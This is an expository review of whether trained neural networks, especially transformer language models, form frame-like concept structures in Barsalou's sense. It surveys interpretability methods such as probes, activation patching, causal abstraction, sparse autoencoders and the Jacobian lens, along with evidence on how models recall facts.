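# Whether trained neural networks develop internal simulators or frame-like concept structures

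## What frames and simulators are, and what it would mean for a network to have them

In cognitive psychology, a frame is a stored structure of knowledge about a kind of thing or event. A person's frame for cars has slots for features such as doors, wheels, engine and colour. It also stores the usual values for each slot and the links between them, so someone who hears about a racing car expects a low body and a loud engine. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) proposed that people think by building simulations from such frames. A simulation is a temporary, partial representation of a particular thing or event, which may be present or absent. Barsalou uses the term "simulator" for a frame together with all the simulations it can produce, and holds that having a concept means having a simulator.

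Nobody builds frames into today's neural networks. Training adjusts a network until it predicts well, whether it is predicting the next word of a text, as a language model does, or a move in a game, a turn in a route, or the next images of a video. Whether this leaves anything like a simulator inside the network is an open question. The question has several parts, and an experiment that settles one can leave the others open. A network could store an object's colour and size separately, with no link between them. It could accurately represent a scene that a text describes and still be unable to predict what happens next in it. A network that could link features, represent scenes and look ahead might still do so in a format unrelated to seeing or hearing.

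### How many cars become one frame

Barsalou's account starts with a person looking at a car. The person attends to a wheel, then a door, then a window, and remembers each. Memory arranges these records by their position on the car, so walking round to the back, lifting the hood and climbing inside all add detail to a single layout. Later, the person can imagine the car when it is gone and anticipate what would come into view on a walk around it in the opposite direction. Memory handles events in the same way but arranges the records by their order in time. For example, the engine roars after the driver presses the pedal and idles after the driver lets up.

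Seeing a second car reactivates the layout of the first, which directs attention to the same regions. The new car's doors attach to the door region, alongside those of the first car. If the person now notices an antenna, the layout gains a region for it. Barsalou distinguishes the regions, which give the frame its structure, from the contents that fill them. Links form between contents from the same car, so the person can recall that car as a whole, while contents that compete for the same region inhibit each other. Frequently used links grow stronger, and old ones fade. After the person has seen many cars, each region has a default content, either an average of what they have seen there or the example with the strongest link.

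Only part of a frame becomes active on a given occasion, and that part is the simulation. Barsalou expects simulations to be sketchy and sometimes wrong. For example, someone who studied the first car's tyres closely may remember the second car with those tyres. One frame can produce unlimited simulations, which is how Barsalou explains why people describe birds differently from day to day but still have a single concept of a bird. Barsalou (2015) kept the idea that a concept gathers information over many encounters, using the bicycle as an example.

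The theory is interesting for networks because it describes how people fill in what the input leaves out. A person who sees a computer from the front can simulate its rear panel, the feel of the keys and what will happen when the power comes on. If a network has simulators, it should fill in missing details in a similar way.

### Slots, values and constraints

Barsalou gives frames four properties. They contain predicates, which are roughly unfilled frames, as in CAR(door = x, window = y). They allow attribute-value bindings, where an attribute is a slot in the frame and a value is whatever fills it in a given case, so "red" can be the value of "colour". They have constraints, which are links between values, so activating one car's doors tends to activate the same car's wheels. They also have recursion, because a value can be the start of another frame. A wheel may begin as a plain round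 volume and, with closer attention, acquire a tyre and a hubcap.

Constraints also limit what people can combine. In Barsalou's example, people find it hard to simulate a running watermelon because a watermelon has no legs. They can easily simulate a running chair because its legs, though of the wrong kind, are in the right places.

In *Evidence for Frames from Human Language*, the linguist Sebastian Löbner (2014) defines a slot, or attribute, more strictly, as a function that gives its possessor exactly one value. On this view, a car has one colour, even if a description leaves it vague ("dark", "tasteful"), and "child" cannot be an attribute in the frame for a person, because a person may have several children. Löbner reports that all of Barsalou's examples fit the rule, and that Barsalou intended it. The rule lets an experimenter check whether two values of the same slot exclude each other,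 and whether values of different slots combine freely except where a constraint limits them.

The four properties work together when a person builds a simulation. The overall shape of the car becomes active first, along with a few regions the person has often attended to. Within each region the possible contents compete, and the winner is the one with the strongest combined association to the region, to the other active regions and to the contents already active in those regions. This happens in all regions at once, so each choice affects the others. Barsalou describes the result as the frame's strongest attractor, the state the process tends toward. If the context fixes a value beforehand, or "clamps" it, the process may end in a different attractor. Clamping the body to that of a pickup truck, for instance, should change the number of doors, the tyres and the likely cargo.

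Barsalou acknowledges that this is a sketch. He does not formalise the theory or specify how constraints govern the combination of concepts, which is the part one would most like to test. Anyone who looks for frames in a network must therefore supply the missing details, and permissive choices will make frames easier to find.

### Older frames, other frames and mental models

The slots and defaults came from artificial intelligence. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, defined a frame as a data structure that represents a familiar type of situation, such as a child's birthday party or a visit to a typical living room. Its top levels hold what is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots, each of which can set conditions on its filler (it must be a person, say, or an object of sufficient value), and some conditions relate the fillers of several slots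 to each other. The slots normally come with default fillers, attached loosely so that facts about the actual party can replace them, and the fillers are usually smaller frames. Minsky's frames already have most of Barsalou's four properties, but they are symbolic structures of the kind a programmer could write down, whereas Barsalou's develop from records of perception and are still made of those records.

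Linguists also use "frame" for something closer to word meaning. Fillmore's *Frame Semantics* (1982) defines a frame as any system of concepts in which understanding one requires understanding the whole. "Sell" means little to a person with no idea of buyers, goods or money. Petruck's *Frame semantics* adds that introducing any one of the concepts makes all of them available. This is a claim about what a word presupposes, and it doesn't require a mechanism for simulating particular sales. A language model can show some command of Fillmore's frame by correctly identifying the buyer and the seller in a sentence, without showing that it can work out what follows when the buyer's cheque bounces.

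Mental models are closer to Barsalou's theory and easier to confuse with it. In psychology, a mental model is a representation of a specific situation that a person reasons with. Barsalou roughly equates mental models with simulations and points out that theories of mental models tend to neglect the stored level that generates the simulations. If a network's internal state matched a described room in every detail, that would be good evidence of a mental model of the room. Evidence of a frame would also have to show that the network's states for many different rooms draw on one stored organisation.

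### A network with schemas and no place to store them

That stored organisation need not be an object that anyone can point to. In the 1980s Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, built a small network to make this case. ("PDP" stands for parallel distributed processing, the study of networks of many simple units, and "schema" is their general word for frames and similar structures.) They chose 40 descriptors of rooms, such as "oven", "sofa", "window" and "very small", and asked two people to imagine offices, kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms and to say which descriptors applied. This produced 80 descriptions of rooms. The network had one unit for each descriptor, and the weight of the connection between units i and j came from how often the two descriptors went together:

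w(i,j) = ln [ p(both on) × p(both off) / ( p(only i on) × p(only j on) ) ]

The weight is positive for things that occur together, negative for things that exclude each other, and zero for things that are independent. Once running, the network changes its units one at a time, always in the direction that raises a single score, the goodness of fit:

G = Σ w(i,j) · a(i) · a(j) + Σ input(i) · a(i)

Here a(i) is the activation of unit i. The first sum is higher for states that fit the connections, and the second is higher for states that fit the input.

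Rumelhart and colleagues then clamped the "oven" unit on, along with "ceiling" to indicate that the topic was a room. The network filled in the rest of a kitchen, including a coffee cup, a sink, a refrigerator and a small room size. Forty on-off units have about a trillion possible states, but from any single clamped descriptor the network ended in one of only five, one for each type of room. The five units for size inhibited one another and so worked as a slot, with "medium" as its default for a bedroom. When the researchers clamped both "bed" and "sofa", the size changed to "large", and an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace appeared. "Window" and "drapes" behaved as a small schema inside the bigger ones, because having both or neither gave a better fit than having one alone.

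This was a demonstration rather than a test, because the researchers calculated the weights instead of letting the network learn them and adjusted the data slightly to bring out certain points. But it makes a strong case that defaults, slots and coordinated change can arise in a system where, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it, "nothing stored corresponds very closely to a schema". The network stores only connection strengths. A schema appears when those connections pull the units into a stable pattern, and lasts only as long as the pattern does.

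Barsalou's frames are closer to this than they may seem. His constraints are also associative links, and his simulations also settle into attractors. *Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems*, by Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues, describes a simulator as a skill for producing representations of a category that suit the context, and one would not expect to find a skill in a single place. So it seems fair to treat "the network has a frame" as a claim about how the network's knowledge is organised and what the network can do with it, however it is stored.

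A usable system of frames needs to keep track of which value belongs to which thing, which is called binding. The room network cannot do this. It has only one "large" unit, so it cannot represent a large bedroom next to a small kitchen and keep track of which is which. Larger networks need some way to solve this problem.

### Where a frame could be in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions in the text (in most language models, only earlier ones), and a second block processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at that position instead of replacing it, and this running vector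 is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Training adjusts a model's weights, which then stay fixed for every text. The model computes its activations, including the residual stream, anew for each input. The natural way to map Barsalou's theory onto this is to treat the frame as something the weights might hold and the simulation as something the activations might hold. A prompt that mentions a pickup truck then corresponds to the clamp.

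The fit is not perfect. Barsalou's simulations and the room network both settle over many rounds of mutual adjustment, whereas a transformer processes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Any settling has to happen within those layers, or across tokens as the model reads back its own output. The division between weights and activations can also blur. A user can describe an invented vehicle, with its own parts and rules, and ask questions about several examples. If the model answers correctly, something like a frame for that vehicle exists temporarily in the activations alone.

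Researchers who look inside transformers often assume that a feature, such as "red" or "is a vehicle", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap and interference between them. This is called superposition, and it works best when only a few features are active at a time. Superposition complicates the search for frames. If the directions for "red" and "fast" happen to overlap, a change to one will look like a change to the other, and an experimenter could mistake the overlap for a constraint between colour and speed.

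Barsalou had doubts about networks, but more about their format than their structure. In a simple network trained by back-propagation (the standard method, which corrects the weights step by step to reduce errors), theorists often treat the input units as a perceptual system and the hidden units between input and output as a conceptual one. Training must start from small random weights, and a different random start produces different hidden patterns for the same input. Barsalou concludes that the hidden patterns relate to what they stand for as arbitrarily as the word "chair" relates to chairs, and are therefore not perceptual. He makes an exception for a network that uses the same associative units to perceive and to think.

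A transformer trained only on text looks like a clear case of what Barsalou objects to, since even its input consists of words. The objection is limited, however, because the relations between the network's patterns can be orderly, with similar things close together, even though random starting weights make the individual numbers arbitrary. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models predict the word matching a description for thousands of object concepts, and found that language prediction alone can produce human-like representations of concepts. This is evidence against the idea that the patterns are arbitrary in every respect that matters, but it doesn't show that the models have frames, because a vector can lead to the right word without having separate places for size and colour. Barsalou also notes that most theories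 of frames make them non-perceptual, so a network could have slots, defaults and constraints and still fail to meet the further condition that simulations use perceptual systems.

### Simulated characters

Writers on AI safety use "simulator" in a different sense, in which a language model simulates authors or characters. A standard reference is *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, which the forum post *llms roleplay characters* still recommends as background. More recently, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters in their first phase of training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge, and it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI. When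 they steered the model away from its Assistant character, it said it was the gavel, the scale of justice and Judgement itself.

In this sense, the whole model is the simulator, and it simulates whoever is speaking. In Barsalou's sense, one mind contains many simulators, for things such as cars, chairs and birthday parties. Evidence for one kind of simulator is not evidence for the other. For example, a model could perfectly imitate how a car mechanic talks without having any organised knowledge of engines.

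The two senses overlap in a scenario quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*. In this scenario, a model contains "author simulator" circuitry, flexible enough to simulate any author, and further circuitry that selects which properties of the author to feed into it. If this were right, the properties would act as slots, and the model would have something close to a Barsalou simulator for the category of authors. The scenario is a conjecture and includes no measurements.

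Engineers use the word "simulator" in a third way, for a program that computes a system's next state from its current one, as a flight simulator does. The closest counterpart inside a network is a world model, which consists of internal states and rules that correspond to those of the network's environment and that the network uses to predict or act. A frame for cars does not need rules for how cars move.

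### What else could produce the same answers

Suppose a language model is given a text in which Ana buys an old pickup truck, and then correctly answers that the truck probably has an open cargo bed, a single row of seats and a manual gearbox. A frame with three slots would explain this answer, but so would several things that are not frames.

The model might have learned separate associations, one from "pickup" to "cargo bed" and another from "pickup" to "single row of seats". Such associations are hard to distinguish from a frame, because the room network had only pairwise associations. A frame should differ in having reusable slots. A seating slot that serves trucks, buses and boats should accept a value that never appeared with that vehicle in training, and the rest of the representation should adjust to suit.

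A feature list is somewhat more organised. It treats a concept as a set of properties, but it does not mark which properties are alternatives or how one bears on another. "Manual gearbox" and "automatic gearbox" are two separate entries. When Barsalou and colleagues draw the two formats side by side, the list for a car has "engine" and "wheels" as bare items, while the frame has an engine slot with the value V4 and a wheels slot with the value 4. Of the rivals to frames, the feature list is probably the one that interpretability researchers most easily mistake for a frame, because one would expect to find separate directions for "red" and "large" under either account.

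Heuristics are local rules that connect a few features of the input to an output without representing the whole situation. For example, one rule might raise the probability of "manual gearbox" when "old" appears with any vehicle. Thousands of such rules could cover nearly every ordinary question about trucks, but they would probably fail in unusual cases, where two rules conflict or none applies.

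The last rival explanation applies only to systems that can look back at their input. If a story mentions early on that Ana's truck is green, and a question about its colour comes twenty sentences later, attention can fetch "green" at that moment, so the model need not have kept any picture of the truck in between. This kind of retrieval is harder when the story changes the colour without stating the new one, for instance when Ana repaints the truck to match her house.

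People also retrieve stored information. In *Concepts as plug & play devices*, Shea (2022) distinguishes thoughts that only call up a stored belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from thoughts that run a simulation. In one series of experiments that Shea describes, people had to predict when water would spill from a tipped glass. Those who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass got it right, so the simulation gave them information they could not retrieve from memory. Shea does not endorse Barsalou's view that concepts are simulations, and thinks that some of the structures behind a simulation, such as the brain's map of space, are not perceptual.

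If people mix retrieval with simulation, a network may well do so too, so proof that it sometimes retrieves would not show that it never simulates. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the sceptical view that language models simulate only in words and symbols, and attributes contradictions between their imagined scenarios to the lack of a persistent, grounded world model. That may be correct, but inconsistency is weaker evidence against simulation than it seems, because the human simulations Barsalou describes are also partial and biased, and two of them can differ about the tyres.

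Researchers cannot decide between these accounts from the model's answer about Ana's truck alone. They also have to read the activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a particular piece of information, and then change the activations to see whether the answer changes as it should if the model has a frame.

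## How researchers look for structure inside a network

A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might rely on the shape of the ears or the shape of the pupils. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses this example to distinguish a system whose behaviour merely fits a rule from one with an internal structure that produces the behaviour. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with slitted pupils could show which rule its behaviour fits, but not where the structure is or what would happen if someone altered it. To learn that, researchers need tools that read or change the network's activations.

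### Probes

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations distinguish large vehicles from small ones. They run the model on a few thousand short texts about vehicles, label each text "large" or "small", and record the activation vector h at one layer and one token. A linear probe then computes

p(large) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a single number, and σ turns any score into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model, to give the correct labels higher probability. The researchers then test the probe on texts not used in training. These texts should differ from the training texts in more than wording, because if "lorry" appears in both sets, the probe may only have learned that lorries are large.

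If a linear probe scores well on held-out texts, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label. However, the probe may have done the computing rather than the model. A probe with enough weights can memorise which words go with which labels, and a probe with its own hidden layers can compute things that the model never computed.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking a probe by training another of the same kind to predict random labels, with each word keeping the same label wherever it occurs. The model cannot have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95% on vehicle size and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is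 weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes were not selective on ELMo, an early language model. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

Control tasks deal with the probe. They don't reveal whether the model uses what the probe finds.

### Changing the activations

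A made-up network can show the difference. It reads a short text about a vehicle and answers whether the vehicle is too big for a small garage. At one layer, its activation has two numbers: h₁ tracks the vehicle's size, and h₂ tracks whether the text contains the word "pickup". The probe computes p(large) = σ(2h₁), while the network's later layers compute p("too big") = σ(3h₂).

| Text | h₁ | h₂ | Probe's p(large) | Network's p("too big") |
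|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pickup | 2 | 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Large van | 2 | −1 | 98% | 5% |
| Small pickup | −2 | 1 | 2% | 95% |
| Small hatchback | −2 | −1 | 2% | 5% |

The probe is right every time. The network gets the large van and the small pickup wrong, but these errors would be easy to miss if nearly all the texts were about large pickups and small hatchbacks. For the large pickup, an experimenter then subtracts 4 from h₁, which changes the activation from (2, 1) to (−2, 1). The probe's estimate drops from 98% to 2%, but the network's answer stays at 95% because nothing after this layer uses h₁ for this question. The activation contains the size, but the answer comes from a heuristic about the word "pickup". The network might still use h₁ for another question, such as what a full tank costs, so a failed intervention is evidence only against the use that the experimenter tested.

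Adding or subtracting a direction in this way is called steering. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector that moves its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this vector can't be the whole mechanism. Steering with a large vector may also take the network to a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. The change in output then shows an effect the direction can have, which may not be what it normally does.

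Activation patching avoids some of this by copying activations from a real run. The experimenter runs the network on a source text, saves the activation at one point, and inserts it at the same point during a run on a base text. In the made-up network, patching from the small hatchback into the large pickup lowers the answer from 95% to 5%. The two texts differ in both size and the word "pickup", so this drop doesn't show that size matters. Patching from the small pickup, which differs only in size, changes nothing. Much of the skill in patching is choosing pairs of texts that differ in only one respect.

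Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so researchers often patch only a subspace, a small set of directions that they think carries one variable. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the subspace, the patched activation is

h′ = h(base) + P · (h(source) − h(base))

This is more precise, but it can create an effect that the network never produces by itself. Suppose the made-up network has a third number, h₃, which is always 0 on ordinary text, and the later layers compute σ(3h₂ + 3h₃). An experimenter searching for a direction that controls the answer might find the one halfway between h₁ and h₃. Patching along it from the small pickup into the large pickup changes (2, 1, 0) into (0, 1, −2), and the answer falls from 95% to 5%. The patch took a difference in h₁, which the later layers ignore, and wrote it into h₃, which they use but which never varies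 on ordinary text, so the result only looks like a successful change of size. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described this illusion, in which the patch activates a dormant pathway, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* It is a good reason to check that a subspace found by search also varies in ordinary use and that the later layers respond to that variation.

### When a network implements an algorithm

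A frame has several parts that should work together, so testing one variable is not enough. Causal abstraction extends patching to whole algorithms. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced a version in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* in which researchers write an algorithm as a set of causally linked variables and pair each variable with a part of the network. They then run both the algorithm and the network on a base input, but give one variable the value it has for a source input and patch the source's activations into the paired part of the network. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Under that pairing, the network implements the algorithm if their outputs agree for every pair of inputs and every swap.

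Agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. The garage network with two numbers gives 16 combinations of base and source. The algorithm "answer 'too big' if the vehicle is large", with size paired to h₁, agrees with the network on 8 of them, which is no better than chance. The algorithm "answer 'too big' if the text contains 'pickup'", paired to h₂, agrees on all 16.

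Researchers don't know in advance which directions to pair with a variable, so Geiger and colleagues later developed a method that learns them. It rotates the activation space, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. A rotation cannot bend or fold the space, although the definition of causal abstraction allows maps that do.

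Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) based an objection on this gap in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm. Different inputs normally produce different activations, so an activation still identifies its input, and a powerful enough map can compute from it whatever variable the algorithm needs. This extends the worry about strong probes to methods that use interventions. In one experiment, their maps reached 100% agreement on a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, even though the language models had random weights and could not do the task.

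Researchers can restrict themselves to linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the assumption that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) links the question to generalisation and prediction. On this approach, a good map should also predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit it. As a further safeguard, researchers can fit the same maps to an untrained network and count only how much better they fit the trained one, much as Hewitt and Liang do with random labels.

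These replies seem good enough for experimental work, though they mean accepting a definition that depends on assumptions about format. They also suggest a test for a frame: an experimenter could fit the map for a seating slot on trucks and cars, freeze it, and check whether it still works for boats. If the map has to be refitted for every vehicle, the slot may come from the map rather than the network.

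### Finding features without choosing them first

Probes and interchange interventions both need the researcher to name a variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for variables on its own. It turns each activation h into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

f = ReLU(A · h + a), ĥ = D · f + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once. This sum is usually |h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ f(i), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

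*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three tests for interpreting a feature, using one that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge, responding to pictures of it and to descriptions in several languages. It was also specific, because only the bridge produced its strongest activations. Finally, it had causal effects on the model's answers. When researchers amplified it and someone asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories, the model named the bridge. Many features do not meet this standard. Beckmann and Queloz note that autoencoders can split or merge a model's real features, or pick up statistical artefacts, and that researchers can misinterpret what they find.

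Even a perfect dictionary of features would only list the features, without grouping them into the slots of a frame. Researchers would have to establish the slots separately, by checking which features exclude each other and which change together.

### Reading activations as words

Another approach translates an activation into words from the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which converts the final vector into scores for each token, and applies it to an earlier layer. This works reasonably well near the end of the network and poorly near the start, because earlier layers do not use the same directions for the same things. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t would change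 the final vector at that position and every later one, and average the result over a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here W is the model's conversion from vectors to token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lists for successive layers showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the output.

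In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues found a real counterpart to the garage network. They recorded the activation that represents a concept, such as a sport, and split it into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, and swapped its choice for another. Swapping along the lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping along the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%, and in 0% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers. So most of what distinguishes one concept from another in these activations has almost no effect on which concept the model names.

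Activity that the lens doesn't show can still affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model continued a passage in the correct tense without "past" appearing in the lens, and that the word appeared once they asked when the events took place. *J-Space*, an explainer on the method, describes a swap that changed a model's answer to a question about a Spanish passage but left its fluent Spanish continuation intact. The model seems to have one route for explicit answers and another for routine prediction. A frame that automatically fills in details no one asked about, such as a pickup's cargo bed, might therefore not appear in the lens.

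The lens detects only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Going by its title, the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* failed to replicate the original method on GPT-2, a far smaller and older model. For questions about frames, the format of the readouts is a larger problem than the noise, because a list containing "green", "truck", "white" and "house" does not show whether the truck or the house is green.

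### Single neurons again

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. A neuron here is one hidden unit in the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, which researchers usually explained by superposition. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now disputes this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) re-examines an early image model with a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also reports that the model's last layer, where almost no neurons had been interpretable, becomes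 99–100% interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture.

For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides technical support, reporting that one model's prediction error rose by just 2.9% when only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons were kept for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that, for the same rise in error across 23 open models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, the computation might still be too large to follow.

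Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron, for example, adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels, so its inputs are unrelated but its output is a single concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

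The reaction has been mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. The evidence so far that single neurons are more readable than most people thought looks fairly strong. But the "John" neuron is a reason for caution when looking for frames, because it promotes a word that fills different slots in the two cases.

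Some large research groups have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift away from fully decomposing networks and towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey judges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable, though not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

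One way to translate activations into prose is to train two language models together, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild it from the description alone. Prose can express relations that a list of words cannot, such as that the truck is green and the house is white. But the describing model has its own knowledge of trucks. If it writes that the truck has an open cargo bed, that detail may come from the activation or from the describing model's own defaults. Probes raise a similar problem, because a probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network. The problem is especially awkward for research on frames, which looks for such defaults in the network being studied.

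### Correspondence and use

A network's activations for colour words may be arranged like the colours themselves, with violet near purple and far from olive. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest correspondence of this kind in three language models trained on text. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence, meaning that relations among the internal states preserve relations among things outside the network. Even if the instruments used to detect it work, such a correspondence does not settle whether the models represent colours.

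Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that correspondence alone is far too easy to find, and that it helps determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. Williams repeats Shea's example of a brain whose neurons differ slightly in colour. Someone could probably match their hues to some set of things in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. Artiga (2026) writes that the use of such correspondences is what is supposed to distinguish structural representations from simple detectors, but doubts that the concept can serve the purposes philosophers have for it.

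Williams divides use into two conditions that an experimenter can test. Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the relations among internal states, not just to each state separately. The experiment on capital cities is some evidence of this, since the network appears to use the offset between a country and its capital. Success relevance requires the system to do better at its task because its internal structure matches the structure outside it. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match those between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the brain were sensitive to the distances between its own patterns, the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

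Success relevance is hard to establish for text-only models, because the way people use colour words also mirrors the relations between colours. A model could succeed by matching the statistics of the words, and its match with the colours would be a side effect. Williams gives the example of Poland moving its capital to Kraków while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Learning to predict the next word reinforces likely words, whether or not they are true. Later training on human ratings reinforces answers that people prefer, which can support a different description of the task. Williams concludes that text-based models might represent the world beyond text, but that researchers have to rule out the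 explanation based on word statistics in each case.

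## Whether attributes are stored in slots

If a network has a colour slot, a single map from activations to colours should return "red" for a red truck, "green" for a parrot and "silver" for a kettle, even for objects it wasn't fitted on. There would be no reason to expect a map fitted on trucks to work for kettles if the network has only separate associations.

Most of the evidence concerns facts about named people, places and companies, because the answers are short and easy to check. Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). The relation may correspond to a slot, with the object as its value.

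### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across a band of layers. If this sharply lowers the probability of the answer, important information normally passes from those earlier tokens to the last one at those layers.

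Recall had three stages. In the early layers, the model adds many associated facts at once to the vector at the subject's last token ("Music"). Geva and colleagues converted this vector into words and measured what share of the top 50 also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Joe Montana, an American football player, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In GPT-2, most of the added information came from the blocks that process each position separately. Cancelling the early ones cut the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for cancelling attention.

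Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last token, and blocking this path lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Finally, in the middle and upper layers, the last token attends to the subject and extracts the answer. Blocking that path lowered the probability by up to 60%. The extraction involves selection, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before attention moved it to the top.

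These stages are consistent with a frame, in which the subject's vector holds the filled slots and the relation selects one, but also with a large collection of associations. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked the subject to the answer. One head in GPT-2 links Korea to Seoul, Haiti to Haitian and Mexican to Hispanic, which looks more like a store of geographical associations than a slot for capitals.

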